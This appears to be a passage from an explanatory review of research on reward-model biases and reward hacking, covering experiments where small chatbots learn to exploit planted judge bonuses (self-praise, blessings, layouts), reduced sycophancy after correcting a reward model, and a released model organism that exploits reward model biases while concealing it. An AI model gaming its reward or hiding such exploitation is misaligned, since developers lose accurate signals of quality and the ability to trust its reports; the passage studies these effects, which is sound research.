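Wang and colleagues reply that it is hard to predict which biases will reach a chatbot, or when. Their reply has some merit. The 0.0% comes from about 250 answers by six mostly small models, too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 200. With a weaker penalty, the formula would also make very rare features common. If λ were 0.05, a gap of 1 would multiply the odds by about 485 million. In real training, though, a feature has to appear in a sampled answer before it can be reinforced, and a run that samples 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance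 of including a feature that occurs once in a million answers.

Rare features can also become more common during training. A chatbot that starts to use unusual layouts for some other reason may later produce wide spacing, much as the search reached triple spaces through a typo. OpenAI's goblin case shows that an odd habit can start out rare and become more common, though "goblin" is a far more natural thing for a chatbot to write than triple spaces.

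### Chatbots trained on a biased score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to test their effects. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, on scores from a larger Qwen model, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout. They tested each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, for a total of eight runs.

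The chatbot learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the fixed layout in the health task. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare in those tasks for the chatbot to discover in the time available, which is a smaller version of the objection about triple spaces. They didn't test this by running the training for longer.

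In the other six runs, the chatbot began exploiting the rewarded feature anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature had accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. By step 116, it was exploiting certain words that accompanied success on the instruction task, but it took until step 478 to exploit self-praise, which accompanied failure. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training on quality makes features of good answers more common before the bonus has had much effect. If the pattern holds more widely, chatbots should quickly learn to exploit preferences for detail or confident wording, since both often accompany good answers.

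Training with a planted bonus for self-praise lowered the chatbot's score on health questions from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. However, the bonus of 0.5 was large and was given every time the feature appeared. The natural biases in the Skywork model raise the reward for some answers and lower it for others, which should make them harder to learn.

Liu, Miao and colleagues come closest to training a chatbot against an audited reward model. They trained two small chatbots on scores from RM-Mistral, once in its original form and once after they had made it depend less on superficial features. The chatbots trained on the corrected scores were less wordy and less sycophantic, at about the same quality. Because the chatbots and the training method were the same, the original reward model must have caused some of the extra wordiness and sycophancy. However,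 Claude Sonnet 5 graded the chatbots, and the corrections covered features named in advance.

Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a bias that a search discovered. It would involve training a chatbot on the Skywork model's rewards and counting how often the ten confirmed attributes appear in its responses before and after training. A simple program could count brackets and triple spaces without a judge.

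A chatbot might also learn about a bias without trial and error. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits reward model biases and conceals that it is doing so. They trained it to do this as a test for auditors, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training. But it shows that a model can pursue high reward model scores as a goal, and such a model wouldn't have to produce triple spaces by accident before exploiting a bias toward them.

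Developers can also use a reward model without training, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Fein and colleagues tried this with 64 answers to each mathematics question. Correcting five reward models for length almost eliminated the link between length and reward, but the share of correct answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. A measurable bias may therefore reduce accuracy very little on a particular task.

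The same selection can spread a feature even when the reward model has no bias toward it. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a chatbot's answers containing the word "AI" were systematically better than its other answers, so outside reward models with no bias toward the word still picked them more often. A search that tested the word on counterfactual pairs would have found no bias in these reward models, but the word would still have spread.
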